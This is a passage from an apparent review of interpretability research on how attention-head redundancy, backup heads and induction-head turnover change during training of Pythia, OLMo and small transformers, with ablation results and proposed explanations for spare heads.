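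Between steps 1,000 and 32,000, the number of components needed to recover the contrast fell from 24 to 17, while the overlap among the first-layer heads increased greatly. The two experiments used slightly different bracket strings, with two bracket types in the restoration test and four in the ablation test. They still show why we shouldn't take a shrinking circuit as a sign that redundancy is shrinking too.

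It is less certain what the first-layer heads were sharing. In a separate test at the final checkpoint, zeroing all eight lowered the contrast by 1.78, but replacing each head's output with its average for that position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore came from losing a constant background rather than information about the particular brackets. If the same was true at step 32,000, the heads may have been interchangeable only as sources of that background. On brackets in natural text, replacing their outputs with averages lowered the contrast by 1.69, compared with 2.28 for zeroing, so these heads do carry specific information in other settings.

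### A small model with no spare heads

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) describes a case where individual heads become more important with training. The model is tiny, with about 600,000 parameters and four layers of four heads. It must look up an answer from a string of characters. Each string has K possible answers, and a two-character selector shows which is right.

The model learns this in two stages. It first learns which K answers go with each string but ignores the selector, so it gives those answers equal probability and its prediction error stays near log K. After a long plateau, it learns to use the selector, and the error falls sharply to almost zero. Sahasrabudhe zeroed each head before, during and after this transition. Zeroing a head had a large effect only in the first layer. The table shows how much the error increased.

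| Stage | K = 10, head 3 | K = 10, other first-layer heads | K = 20, head 3 | K = 20, other first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.019 | At most 0.012 | 0.022 | At most 0.015 |
| During | 1.41 | 1.27 to 1.30 | 1.72 | 1.03 to 1.07 |
| After | 3.65 | 3.13 to 3.37 | 3.69 | 3.28 to 3.61 |

The main change after the transition is that removing any one of the four first-layer heads does much more damage. None of them is dispensable in the finished model, which is the opposite of what happened to copying in the larger Pythia models. Sahasrabudhe describes head 3 as dominant during the transition and all four heads as critical afterwards, which would mean that the task came to depend on more heads. But during the transition head 3 leads only narrowly with ten possible answers, and the other three heads already matter a great deal in both cases.

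These numbers probably overstate how much each head contributes to using the selector. If an ablation only made the model ignore the selector, the error would return to the plateau of 2.30 for K = 10 and 3.00 for K = 20. Every measured increase is larger than that. The damaged model does worse than one that guesses evenly among the K answers, so zeroing a head must also disrupt how the model reads the string or make it confident in wrong answers. Sahasrabudhe acknowledges that zeroing gives later layers unfamiliar inputs, and leaves mean ablation to future work.

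The rise from the middle stage to the last one is also partly because the model can't yet use the selector reliably halfway through the transition, so removing a head does less damage at that point. The results come from a single training run for each K. They also include no joint removals, so they can't show whether the heads depend on one another or their effects simply add up.

### How a compact circuit can have backups

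The smallest sufficient set and the smallest destroying set can move independently. Suppose that a behaviour has n interchangeable heads and works whenever at least m of them are present. Then:

smallest sufficient set = m

smallest destroying set = n − m + 1

The second line follows because removing n − m heads still leaves m, so the experimenter has to remove one more. If a single head produces the behaviour on its own and has no backup, both numbers are 1. If training then adds two backups, one head is still enough, but stopping the behaviour now requires removing all three. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit would correctly find one head both times, but it would miss the increase in how many heads must be removed to stop the behaviour.

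A single change can move the two numbers in opposite directions. Suppose the rest of the model subtracts 3.5 from the logit difference, and training doubles what each of the six additive heads from earlier adds.

| Each head adds | Intact logit difference | Fewest heads that give the right answer | Fewest removals that give the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2.0 | +8.5 | 2 | 5 |

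The same six heads contribute in the intact model before and after the change, but one researcher would report that the circuit has halved in size, and another that the behaviour has become more redundant.

This could explain some of the conflict between the copying results, where Dong counted removals, and the bracket results, where Ji and colleagues counted restored components. It doesn't explain the agreement results. The agreement gap in Pythia 1B grew by only 8% after step 2,000, and Yao and colleagues' neuron count includes a necessity test. If strong backups had formed outside the selected set, removing the set would have closed less of the gap, and the count would have tended to rise. The count fell instead, which is evidence that agreement came to depend more on fewer neurons at the subject noun.

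That evidence has limits. A set passes the test if removing it closes half of the gap, so other routes can still supply the other half. The ranking is also poor at finding idle backups, because it scores neurons by what they do in the intact model. If a model had such backups, a set might have to extend far down the ranking to include them.

### Task, unit and timing

Model size can't explain all of the disagreement, because three of the studies tested the final checkpoint of the same model, Pythia 1B. No single head is necessary for copying, while one head accounts for about two thirds of the signal for agreement. For brackets, the effects of removing the first-layer heads one at a time nearly add up to the effect of removing them together. Redundancy therefore seems to depend on the behaviour as well as the model, although part of the contrast could arise because the studies measured copying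 by accuracy and the other two behaviours by continuous measures.

The lookup model has only 16 heads, which may be too few for any to be redundant. But Xu's recall model was also small by current standards, and several of its first-layer heads had overlapping functions.

The count also depends on what is treated as one component. In the agreement circuit, most of the shrinkage was in neurons, and the number of important heads was low from the start. Many neurons can feed one head, so the number of neurons can fall without changing how many heads an experimenter would have to remove. The bracket study counts a whole MLP, which has 8,192 neurons in Pythia 1B, as one component, the same as a single head. Its drop from 24 components to 13 is therefore a different kind of change from the agreement study's drop from 42 neurons to 21.

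None of the longer records shows a simple trend. In the bracket study, redundancy among the first-layer heads appears to increase between steps 1,000 and 32,000, then decrease by step 143,000. The agreement circuit in Pythia 1B halved in size between steps 8,000 and 18,000, then nearly doubled by step 50,000. For copying, we have only an early and a late checkpoint, so we can't tell whether redundancy grew steadily or rose and then partly fell.

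## Do the same heads carry a behaviour throughout training?

The heads that carry a behaviour often change during training. A model can learn a skill early and keep it through this change, which is called turnover. Removing a head late in training may therefore have no effect simply because the head no longer carries the skill it once did. Turnover can't explain every case, though, since in Dong's two larger models no single head, old or new, was necessary for copying at the end of training.

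Research on this question starts from the sharp transition that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. Over a short period early in training, induction heads appeared, the training error curve showed a bump, and models became much better at using earlier text. They measured this last ability by how much lower a model's error was at the 500th token than at the 50th. They also ablated heads at many checkpoints, and in small models, removing the induction heads weakened this ability. It was natural to assume that the heads formed in the transition then stayed in place.

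### Heads that lose the induction pattern

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (June 2026), Xu tested that assumption on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that has seven billion parameters but uses only about one billion for each token. The paper describes ten checkpoints per model, although its limitations section gives eight for OLMoE.

At each checkpoint, Xu ran the model on 2,000 sequences of random tokens of the form A B … A and recorded where each head attended from the second A. A head's selectivity is its attention to B's position divided by its average attention to other positions. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its selectivity was above 50. Because Xu tested every head at every checkpoint, this method could also find heads that were induction heads early in training but not later.

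Xu compared the first set of induction heads with the last using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the first set is {A, B} and the last is {B, C}, one head out of three is in both, so the overlap is 0.33. The overlap is also 0.33 if the first set is {A} and the last is {A, B, C}, even though no head has left the set.

Both kinds of change occurred. The head counts below follow from the overlaps and other figures in the paper.

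| Model | First set | Kept | Lost | Joined | Final set | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.29 |

In Pythia 1B and OLMoE, three of the five original heads lost the pattern. OLMo 1B kept its one original head and gained two more, so its overlap is low because of the added heads. Comparing only the start and end of training misses some turnover in OLMo 1B. Three heads passed the screen at 23 billion tokens, but at least one of the final three did not yet pass, so at least one other head must have passed then and later stopped passing.

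The changes in OLMoE were far too large to be noise around the threshold. The selectivity of its two most selective heads at the start fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Some changes in other models were less clear. One of Pythia's two leading heads fell from 164 to roughly the threshold, and a head in OLMo 1B that became selective late in training finished at only 56. Thresholds between 30 and 100 gave overlaps of 0.2 to 0.5.

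These induction heads are only the strongest of a larger group. At the end of training, 33 of Pythia 1B's 128 heads attended to the induction target clearly more than to a randomly chosen position, up from 20 at step 1,000. Some of the turnover is therefore a change in ranking among heads that all attend to the induction target to some degree.

Xu also reports that two thirds of the final induction heads already pass the screen within the first 2% of training, which seems to conflict with the previous result. Pythia 1B shows how both can be true. At six billion tokens, two of its three final heads had the pattern, but so did three others that later lost it. A researcher looking at that checkpoint would have found most of the final heads but couldn't have known which of the five would keep the pattern.

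The number of heads that carry a behaviour can stay fairly steady while many of the individual heads change. In OLMoE, the number of heads that attend mainly to the current token rose only from 37 to 44, but 22 of the original heads stopped doing so and 29 others started. The exception was attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains. Their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia 1B, from 11 to 202 in OLMo 1B and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and all of the original sinks were still sinks at the end.

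### Do the old heads still matter?

A head that has lost its attention pattern may still have a causal role, so Xu also removed the heads. Some former induction heads had become attention sinks, and others had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second A to the first A instead of to B. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when Xu zeroed each group.

| Model | Heads removed | At formation | At the end |
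|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Former induction heads, now sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B | Final induction heads | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE | Former induction heads, of both kinds | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE | L6H1, now a duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE | L10H2, now a sink | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE | Heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| OLMoE | L3H15, always a duplicate-token head | – | −3.2 |

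Xu concludes that whether a head keeps its causal role depends on what it turns into. The heads that became sinks stopped contributing to induction, while L6H1 kept contributing even though its induction selectivity had fallen from 156 to 1. L3H15 never had the induction pattern, yet removing it lowered accuracy much more than removing random heads from the same layer, which lowered it by about 0.5 points on average.

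The drops are hard to compare across checkpoints because the intact models scored so low on this test by the end. Pythia 1B and OLMoE got only about 4% to 5% of the sequences right at their final checkpoints, and OLMo 1B got 1%, so no ablation could lower accuracy by more than about five points. At formation, ablating two of the groups lowered it by more than ten points, so the intact models must have scored higher then. The change from −10.3 to −4.0 in OLMoE therefore doesn't show that the former induction heads lost more than half of their importance. If the intact model scored 4.5% at the end, removing those heads eliminated almost 90% of its remaining accuracy. A fair comparison would express each drop as a share of the intact model's accuracy at that checkpoint.

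In OLMoE, removing the former induction heads eliminates most of the remaining accuracy, and so does removing the heads that joined later. Neither group can perform the task without the other, so they aren't backups for each other. They could be stages of one process, but so little accuracy remained before the removals that any serious damage would look similar.

The low scores also make it less certain that Pythia's old heads are inactive. A change of 0.3 points is six sequences out of 2,000, and random removals have shifted this model's accuracy by far more. Xu allowed for this by comparing each result with four to eight random sets of heads. The evidence that Pythia's old heads are inactive is still fairly convincing, because they no longer attend to the relevant tokens and removing all three together has no effect.

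The evidence on L10H2, the OLMoE head that became a sink, is weaker. Its selectivity was only 59 at the start, and Xu gives no separate result for removing it at that stage, so it may never have mattered much. It is also a single head, so redundancy could be hiding its role.

Duplicate-token heads help with induction, but how they help is less clear. Xu describes finding the earlier A as a step in induction, but Olsson and colleagues' two-head account has no such step. OLMoE may combine the two methods. It is the only one of the three models in which induction heads became duplicate-token heads, and each model comes from a single training run.

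### Subject-verb agreement moves to another head

Yao and colleagues recorded a more gradual change in how Pythia 1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They scored each head at each checkpoint by the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency. Three heads carried nearly all the information about the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb.

| Training step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
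|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The three scores add up to roughly 77% to 87% at each of these checkpoints. As L13H7's score rose, the other two together fell by a similar amount. The behaviour seems to have moved from those two heads to L13H7, with the heads contributing additively for a time. A true backup head would have kept a low score as long as the original heads were working. These scores don't show whether L15H7 could still take over again at the end of training if L13H7 were missing, since testing that would require removing both heads together.

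The neurons that supply the information changed less than the heads did. To find which heads each important neuron worked through, Yao and colleagues changed the neuron's output twice, the second time holding a particular head at its original value. If the effect disappeared the second time, the neuron had been working through that head. Early in training, the neurons worked mainly through L15H7. In the middle, many worked through both L15H7 and L13H7, and by the end most worked through L13H7.

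The new head doesn't do quite the same thing as the old one. At step 2,000, L15H7 took the subject's number almost entirely from the subject. At the end of training, L13H7 also took it from the preposition, about half as much as from the subject. In "The keys to the cabinet", the model by then evidently stored some information about "keys" at the word "to".

Results from the ten versions of Pythia 410M suggest that this kind of turnover is common but not inevitable. The leading head changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in six of them, including the two whose training error spiked, and at least one of the top three heads changed in all ten. Even a head that scored 85.0% at step 2,000 had fallen behind a head six layers earlier by the end, while in another run the leading head rose from 80.4% to 87.6%.

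### Two heads for ambiguous words

A very small model shows turnover between two heads in the same layer. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models separate the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's vectors for "lamb" in the two sentences, and how well such distances predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were.

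In Pythia 14M, which has 24 heads, researchers picked out heads 1 and 2 of the third layer. Attention from these heads to the clarifying word rose at about the time the model improved at the task. To ablate a head, the researchers zeroed the matrices that determine its attention weights, so it could no longer attend selectively. They did this at every checkpoint.

The harm from removing head 1 came earlier in training than the harm from removing head 2. Removing both heads did harm more consistently throughout training, and did more harm than removing the layer's other two heads. Rivière and Trott tentatively call this pattern "passing the baton".

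The two heads don't seem to do the same thing, though. When the researchers put extra words between the clarifying word and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", while head 2 attended mainly to "of". Head 2 is probably close to a plain previous-token head, which works on the original sentences because the clarifying word comes just before the noun. The ablations used only those sentences, so we don't know whether the model got worse at the longer ones as it came to depend on head 2.

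The model was never good at this task. At the end of training, its distances explained about 15% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 52% for Pythia 410M. Nine other training runs of Pythia 14M improved at about the same steps. But the head that attended most strongly to the clarifying word was in the third layer in about half of those runs and in the fourth layer in the others.

In Pythia 410M, Rivière and Trott removed six heads that attended to clarifying words in many kinds of sentence. The effect was about 30 times smaller than in the 14M model. In the model's last layers, step 1,000 was the only step at which this effect differed from that of removing comparison heads. Harm that appears early and later disappears could mean that other heads had taken over the function or that the model had gained spare heads. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's heads overlap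 in function, but only removing larger groups of heads could distinguish the two explanations.

### From copying to recognising a task

Heads can also change function during training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in ten-example prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

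In seven Pythia models, each tracked through eight checkpoints, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had first shown an induction pattern as strong as that of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then declined as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

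Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. In the first, a head learns simple copying (induction), which helps it learn the more useful skill of representing a task (the function-vector skill), and then it stops copying. In the second, the head ends up doing both, and its induction score falls only because its attention is divided between them. They prefer the first. If the function-vector skill depended on combining the two, heads with no significant induction pattern should matter less, but removing those heads from fully trained models still greatly reduced accuracy on tasks taught by example. However, some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so not every head needs to learn induction first.

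The first explanation also needs stronger evidence that these heads stopped contributing to copying. The induction score measures only where a head attends, whereas the function-vector score comes from an intervention. L6H1 in OLMoE, for example, still mattered for induction after completely losing its induction pattern. Removing the former induction heads at several checkpoints and testing copying each time would show whether they had stopped contributing.

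### When the pattern and the effect come apart

A head can also start to matter before its attention pattern appears. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* reports that in two models, removing the heads that would later attend to the first token already did harm about two billion training tokens before that pattern formed. The paper calls this "function without form". The heads may instead have been doing a different job at that stage, with the harm coming from the loss of that job.

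The same paper also found the reverse at one checkpoint, where a group of previous-token heads had a sharp attention pattern but removing them did no more harm than removing random heads. The paper concludes that heads can have a clear pattern without having a function. That may be right, but other heads could have supplied the same information after the removal. Removing all heads with any previous-token attention at once would be a better test.

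Changes in a head's output can come earlier still. In Pythia 1B, Xu measured the participation ratio of L4H4, roughly the number of independent directions in which its output varies across the test sequences. This rose from 2.6 to 27 by about 0.5 billion tokens, when the head still paid almost no attention to the induction target. Its induction selectivity first passed 50 at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint. However, a more varied output isn't evidence that the model was using it.

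Whether a pattern has an effect also depends on the task. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost no more accuracy on tasks taught by example than when random heads were removed. Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure, which compares error early and late in a text. On that measure, the same induction heads mattered more than the function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as model size increased.

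### Different heads, same algorithm?

Tigges and colleagues accept that the heads carrying out a task can change during training, but argue that the method those heads use usually stays the same. In Pythia 160M, the head L4H6 became a name mover after about four billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. L5H9 was the model's main successor head, meaning it made the next item in a series more likely, such as "12" after "11". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as L11H0 began to show more of it. The model's performance on the tasks that use these heads stayed about the same.

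To find out whether the model's method had changed too, they worked out how Pythia 160M does the IOI task at the end of training, and found much the same three steps as in GPT-2 small. In the first step, induction heads detect the repeated name. In the last, copy-suppression heads help the name movers by lowering the repeated name's score.

Tigges and colleagues gave each step a percentage. For the last step, it is the direct effect of the name movers and copy-suppression heads on the logit difference, divided by the direct effect of all heads. For the other two steps, it compares the influence of the expected kinds of head on the next step with the influence of all earlier heads. They looked for each kind of head again at every checkpoint they tested, so the percentages don't depend on the same heads filling each role throughout training. For example, heads A and B might be the name movers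 at one checkpoint and supply 80% of the direct effect. If C has replaced B by the next checkpoint but the total is still 80%, the percentage doesn't change.

Once the circuit had formed, all three percentages stayed fairly level and did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The same held in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers also appeared at a similar point in models of different sizes, after about two to eight billion tokens. If the method is this stable, researchers can learn a good deal about other checkpoints or models by analysing one checkpoint or a small model, even when the heads involved differ.

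The sets of components were less stable. Tigges and colleagues compared the circuits for four tasks across checkpoints, again using Jaccard overlap. Components joined and left the circuits throughout training, although each circuit gradually became more like its final version. Larger models had more stable circuits, but the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed significantly even late in training.

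This is good evidence for IOI, the only task for which they tested the method itself. But the percentages can't detect every change of method. The first step's percentage counts induction heads and duplicate-token heads together, so a model could switch from one to the other without affecting the score. Heads in OLMoE made this switch. In Pythia, the 160M model uses no duplicate-token heads for IOI, while larger models do. The last step's percentage combines copying the right name with suppressing the wrong one. The balance between the two can matter a lot, since copy suppression works against the right answer in GPT-2 small.

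Tigges and colleagues also warn that their tasks are simple enough for small models and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of methods. Learning a task from examples may be one of these harder tasks. Pythia models began to improve at it around step 1,000, long before function-vector heads appeared, yet those heads matter most at the end of training. The models must have changed their method as well as the heads they use, unless an early form of function-vector heads was already contributing.

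Much of the disagreement is about how finely to describe a method. From step 2,000 onwards, Pythia 1B handled agreement by copying the subject's number to the position just before the verb. The heads later gained a second source for that number, the preposition, so the method changed only if its description includes where the number comes from. The broader description is enough to explain what the model does, but predicting the effect of removing L15H7 also requires knowing the training step.

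## Why would training produce spare heads?

Nobody removes heads from a language model in ordinary use, so it is odd that models can cope with losing them. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect prediction error. A head that contributes nothing until another head fails has no effect on that error, so training has no direct way to build or keep it. Additive heads are less puzzling because each one helps in the intact model, but we still need to explain why several heads would do work that one could do. Researchers have proposed several explanations and tested some of them, mostly in very small models or image classifiers.

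### Dropout

Training with dropout would directly favor backups, because dropout disables parts of the network at random. Wang and colleagues suggested this explanation when they found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, but they didn't test it. Ordinary dropout switches off individual units, not whole heads. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) describes a stronger version that drops entire heads during training, so that random subsets of heads have to do the same job. Training a model that way would clearly favor spare heads.

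The main evidence against dropout as the cause of spare heads is that Chinchilla 7B, trained without dropout, still compensates when attention layers are removed. *The Hydra Effect* concludes that this disproves Wang and colleagues' explanation, but dropout could still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Training the same model with and without dropout would show whether it did.

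*The Hydra Effect* conjectures an alternative explanation, "natural dropout". If training updates occasionally break a component, a model with backups would lose less performance when that happens. Some of Pythia 1B's early induction heads did lose their function during training, but that doesn't show that such losses encourage backups to form.

### Several heads may learn faster than one

The most direct experiment is in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, which studies a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of the first two. The model had to give the label of the matching image. Labels changed at random between inputs, so the model couldn't memorise them and had to copy the right one from the context.

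At first the model guessed between the two labels it had seen, with about 50% accuracy. Accuracy then rose sharply to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer. All eight heads in that layer eventually showed some induction behaviour, but head 3 showed it first and most strongly.

Head 3, the induction head described earlier, did about as well alone as the other seven heads did together. Removing any one of those seven had almost no visible effect on accuracy, so the usual test would have made them all look irrelevant. Keeping only one head in the layer was much more informative, because some of the weaker heads also did well alone, and heads with stronger induction patterns did better. The first layer also had spare heads. Each of its three previous-token heads was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance.

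To test whether the network needed all these heads to learn, the researchers retrained it from the same random starting point once for each of the eight second-layer heads, keeping only that head active in the layer throughout training. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, but the sharp improvement came later than in the full network. The extra heads seem to have sped up learning without being necessary for the final result. The researchers hadn't used dropout, so it can't explain the redundancy here.

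Head 3 was also the quickest to learn by itself, which may be why it became the strongest in the full network. But the other heads learned in a different order when trained alone. Head 1 emerged second in the full network but was the third slowest by itself. The paper suggests that head 3's presence may have helped head 1 learn sooner.

This is the best-tested explanation for duplicate heads, but the experiment has a confound. A network with one active head in its second layer also has fewer working weights, so it could learn more slowly because it is smaller. A comparison with one large head that has as many weights as the original eight would help separate the effect of the number of heads from the effect of size.

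### Why duplicates might stay

Faster learning doesn't explain why the extra heads remain once the model has learned the task, but a simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose the right output is 1, each of n heads contributes w, and the loss is ½(1 − nw)². Gradient descent raises each head's contribution at a rate of 1 − nw, so the total rises at n(1 − nw). At the same learning rate, eight heads therefore close the gap eight times as fast as one, and each ends up supplying an eighth of the output. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so further training doesn't shift the output to a single head.

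*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified attention model. If the model's h heads start out identical, they all converge on the most useful attention pattern, and each supplies 1/h of the output that pattern requires. Heads that start out nearly identical follow the same path for a time.

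They also trained a small transformer with three heads on sequences in which each token depended on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. With too little training data, the model learned fewer of the patterns.

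The theory assumes as many heads as patterns, so every head eventually learns its own pattern. If a model had more heads than patterns to learn, the extra ones might keep sharing the first pattern. That would produce spare heads, but it is an extrapolation from the proofs. The theory also implies that heads overlap most early in training and less later, whereas in Pythia the overlap between heads that copy seems to have grown during training.

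Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same output. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) describes how this creates flat directions in training, along which the weights can change without affecting the model's predictions. Its examples include rotations of a head's internal vectors, which don't change how much each head contributes, but the same reasoning applies to duplicate heads. If two heads copy the same information from the same place, contributions of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same effect as 0.9 and 0.1, or 1 and 0. Prediction error is the same for all of these splits, so it alone doesn't push training toward any one of them. This is a mathematical argument for why duplicates could persist, and it still needs testing in trained language models.

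### Averaging out noise

Duplicates could also be useful in the finished model because averaging several noisy estimates gives a more accurate one. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues found evidence of this in image classifiers. They kept a random subset of the neurons in a network's last hidden layer, removed the rest, and tested the network without retraining it.

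In a network with 512 such neurons, trained on a standard set of small photographs, about 100 neurons chosen at random could classify nearly all the training images correctly. The researchers call such a group a clone. Clones carried almost the same information as the full layer and differed from one another only by small, unrelated errors. Beyond the size of one clone, the avoidable part of the error on new images shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of neurons, so four times as many neurons would halve it. The extra neurons therefore improve predictions slightly, even though the network can lose many of them with little harm.

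Without dropout, clones formed only when the network was trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and classified every training image correctly. A network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of images, still got about 8% of its training images wrong and formed no clones, even with 8,192 neurons in its last layer.

The second condition makes it doubtful that this explains spare heads in language models, which can't predict ordinary text perfectly. It might still apply to a narrow skill such as copying. In one of the image classifiers that Doimo and colleagues studied, random groups of neurons kept improving for about 20 passes through the data after the full network had reached zero training error. It is conjecture that attention heads behave similarly, but if they do, redundancy could grow after a model has mastered a skill, as it may have done for copying in Pythia.

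It is also unclear whether weight decay would encourage duplicate heads. The penalty grows with the square of each weight, so replacing one output weight of 1 with two of 0.5 would halve the penalty from 1 to 0.5. But a head's contribution depends on the product of two matrices. If we treat these as single numbers a and b, the minimum penalty a² + b² is 2 for one head contributing 1, and the minimum total is also 2 for two heads contributing 0.5 each. The second head also needs weights for its attention pattern, so weight decay could even favour fewer heads.

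### Refining a running prediction

These explanations suit heads that all contribute in the intact model, but a backup head that does little on a task until another head is removed needs a different explanation. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream carries an estimate of the final prediction and each layer reduces the remaining error.

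Suppose the stream contains a signal that a name needs copying. An early head copies the name, and its output cancels the signal, so a later head that could do the same job has little to respond to. If an experimenter removes the early head, the signal remains and the later head copies the name instead. Training would keep the later head because it is useful on other text, where the early head does less.

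The behaviour of the eight backup name movers in the intact model fits this account. Wang and colleagues found that four behaved much like the main name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. These heads evidently had some function of their own before any heads were removed.

Rushing and Nanda also tested whether a head responds to its own output. They added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads, then ran the model again. One head in GPT-2 medium, L21H1, contributed less to the correct token the second time, and the more of its output they added, the less it contributed. This is what the hypothesis predicts. But some other heads contributed more after the same treatment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a head's output signals that its job is done.

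The hypothesis also doesn't fit previous-token and induction heads, which later components don't seem to repair. It can't explain overlap within one layer either, as among the four first-layer heads in Xu's recall model, because none of them receives the others' output. Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative. They also warn that some self-repair may be a by-product of other mechanisms, which doesn't require training to have produced spare heads. This happens when LayerNorm rescales the residual stream, or when the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied has less to suppress.

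### When spare heads do harm

Extra heads can also make predictions worse, so training should tend to silence them. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyse this in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Its input contains one token that carries a signal and several that contain only noise. The model has to pick out the signal token, and its output is the average of what its heads retrieve.

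In standard attention, each head's weights must sum to one. A head that doesn't recognise the signal still has to attend to something, so it adds noise to the average. One alternative, softmax-1, adds a constant c when computing the weights:

weight = exp(score) / (c + sum of exp(scores))

With five tokens that all score 0, standard attention gives each a weight of 0.2. With c = 20, each gets 0.04, so the head contributes little. If one token scores 7, it still gets a weight of about 0.98.

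Sagitova and colleagues prove that standard attention can't eliminate the error in this model if the signal can point in either of two opposite directions. A head that detects one direction will miss the other. Giving each head a fixed weight in the average doesn't solve the problem, because which heads should output nothing depends on the input. With softmax-1, the error can approach zero as the signal gets stronger.

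The trained model had spare heads anyway. The researchers started with eight heads and could remove all but roughly one for each direction of the signal without much loss. How much spare heads hurt the model also depends on the task. Sagitova and colleagues note that redundant components become harmless in the limit in models that learn a linear regression from examples in their input.

These results hold for the simplified model, but it has only one layer and no residual stream. In a real transformer, a head with nothing relevant to attend to can put its attention on the first token, as many heads in Pythia and OLMo come to do. That may reduce the noise the head adds, and so weaken the training pressure to remove it or change its function.

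### Can further training remove the redundancy?

If spare heads are left over from the way a model learned, more training might concentrate the behaviour in fewer components. Senthil Kumar (2026) tried this in *Circuit Condensation* with four behaviours in eight models of up to four billion parameters. The method works on the connections between components, such as the path from one head to a later MLP.

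Each round, the method ranks the remaining connections and cuts the weakest (at first, the bottom 30%). A cut connection carries the value it would have on a similar prompt with a different answer. The method then trains a small set of added weights so that the pruned model's output matches the original's. It keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than five percentage points and perplexity on other text, a measure of error, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise it undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

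In 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, the resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best search that left the weights unchanged, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same procedure without changing any weights gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction came from the training rather than a better search. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, and a matched circuit from the unchanged model had 61.

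Senthil Kumar then removed all the retained connections and left the rest of the model intact. The table shows median accuracy.

| Behaviour | Nothing removed | Retained connections removed | Same number of random connections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (chance is 0.50) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Copying repeated tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
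| Completing Python documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

After condensation, the rest of the model could not replace the retained circuit, but some redundancy remained inside the circuit. In circuits with at most eight connections, every connection was typically individually necessary, but across all four behaviours the median share of necessary connections was only 2.5% to 15%.

This shows that a model can perform these behaviours with far fewer connections than it originally used, but not that the original model could have done without the rest. The training changed the weights of the remaining components, so they may now perform functions that the others used to perform. The removed connections may also have mattered for other behaviours, since perplexity on a separate collection of text rose by a median of 9%.

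We can conclude even less about backup heads from this result. The condensed circuit for indirect object identification kept five of the eight backup name movers. The method may have dropped the other three only because it ranks connections by their importance while the main name movers are working, and backups do little then.

In a control experiment, Senthil Kumar trained the added weights without cutting any connections, and the behaviour stayed as spread out as before. This is probably weak evidence that training has no tendency to concentrate a behaviour by itself. The goal was to match the original model, and with every connection open the output presumably matched already, so there was almost nothing to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning on the tasks did shrink the circuits to about half their size, though it also raised perplexity by 37%.

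Spare heads might have helped a model learn even if the finished model could lose all of them without harm. The extra heads in the small induction network seem to have helped in this way.

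## How can an experimenter detect redundancy that single ablations miss?

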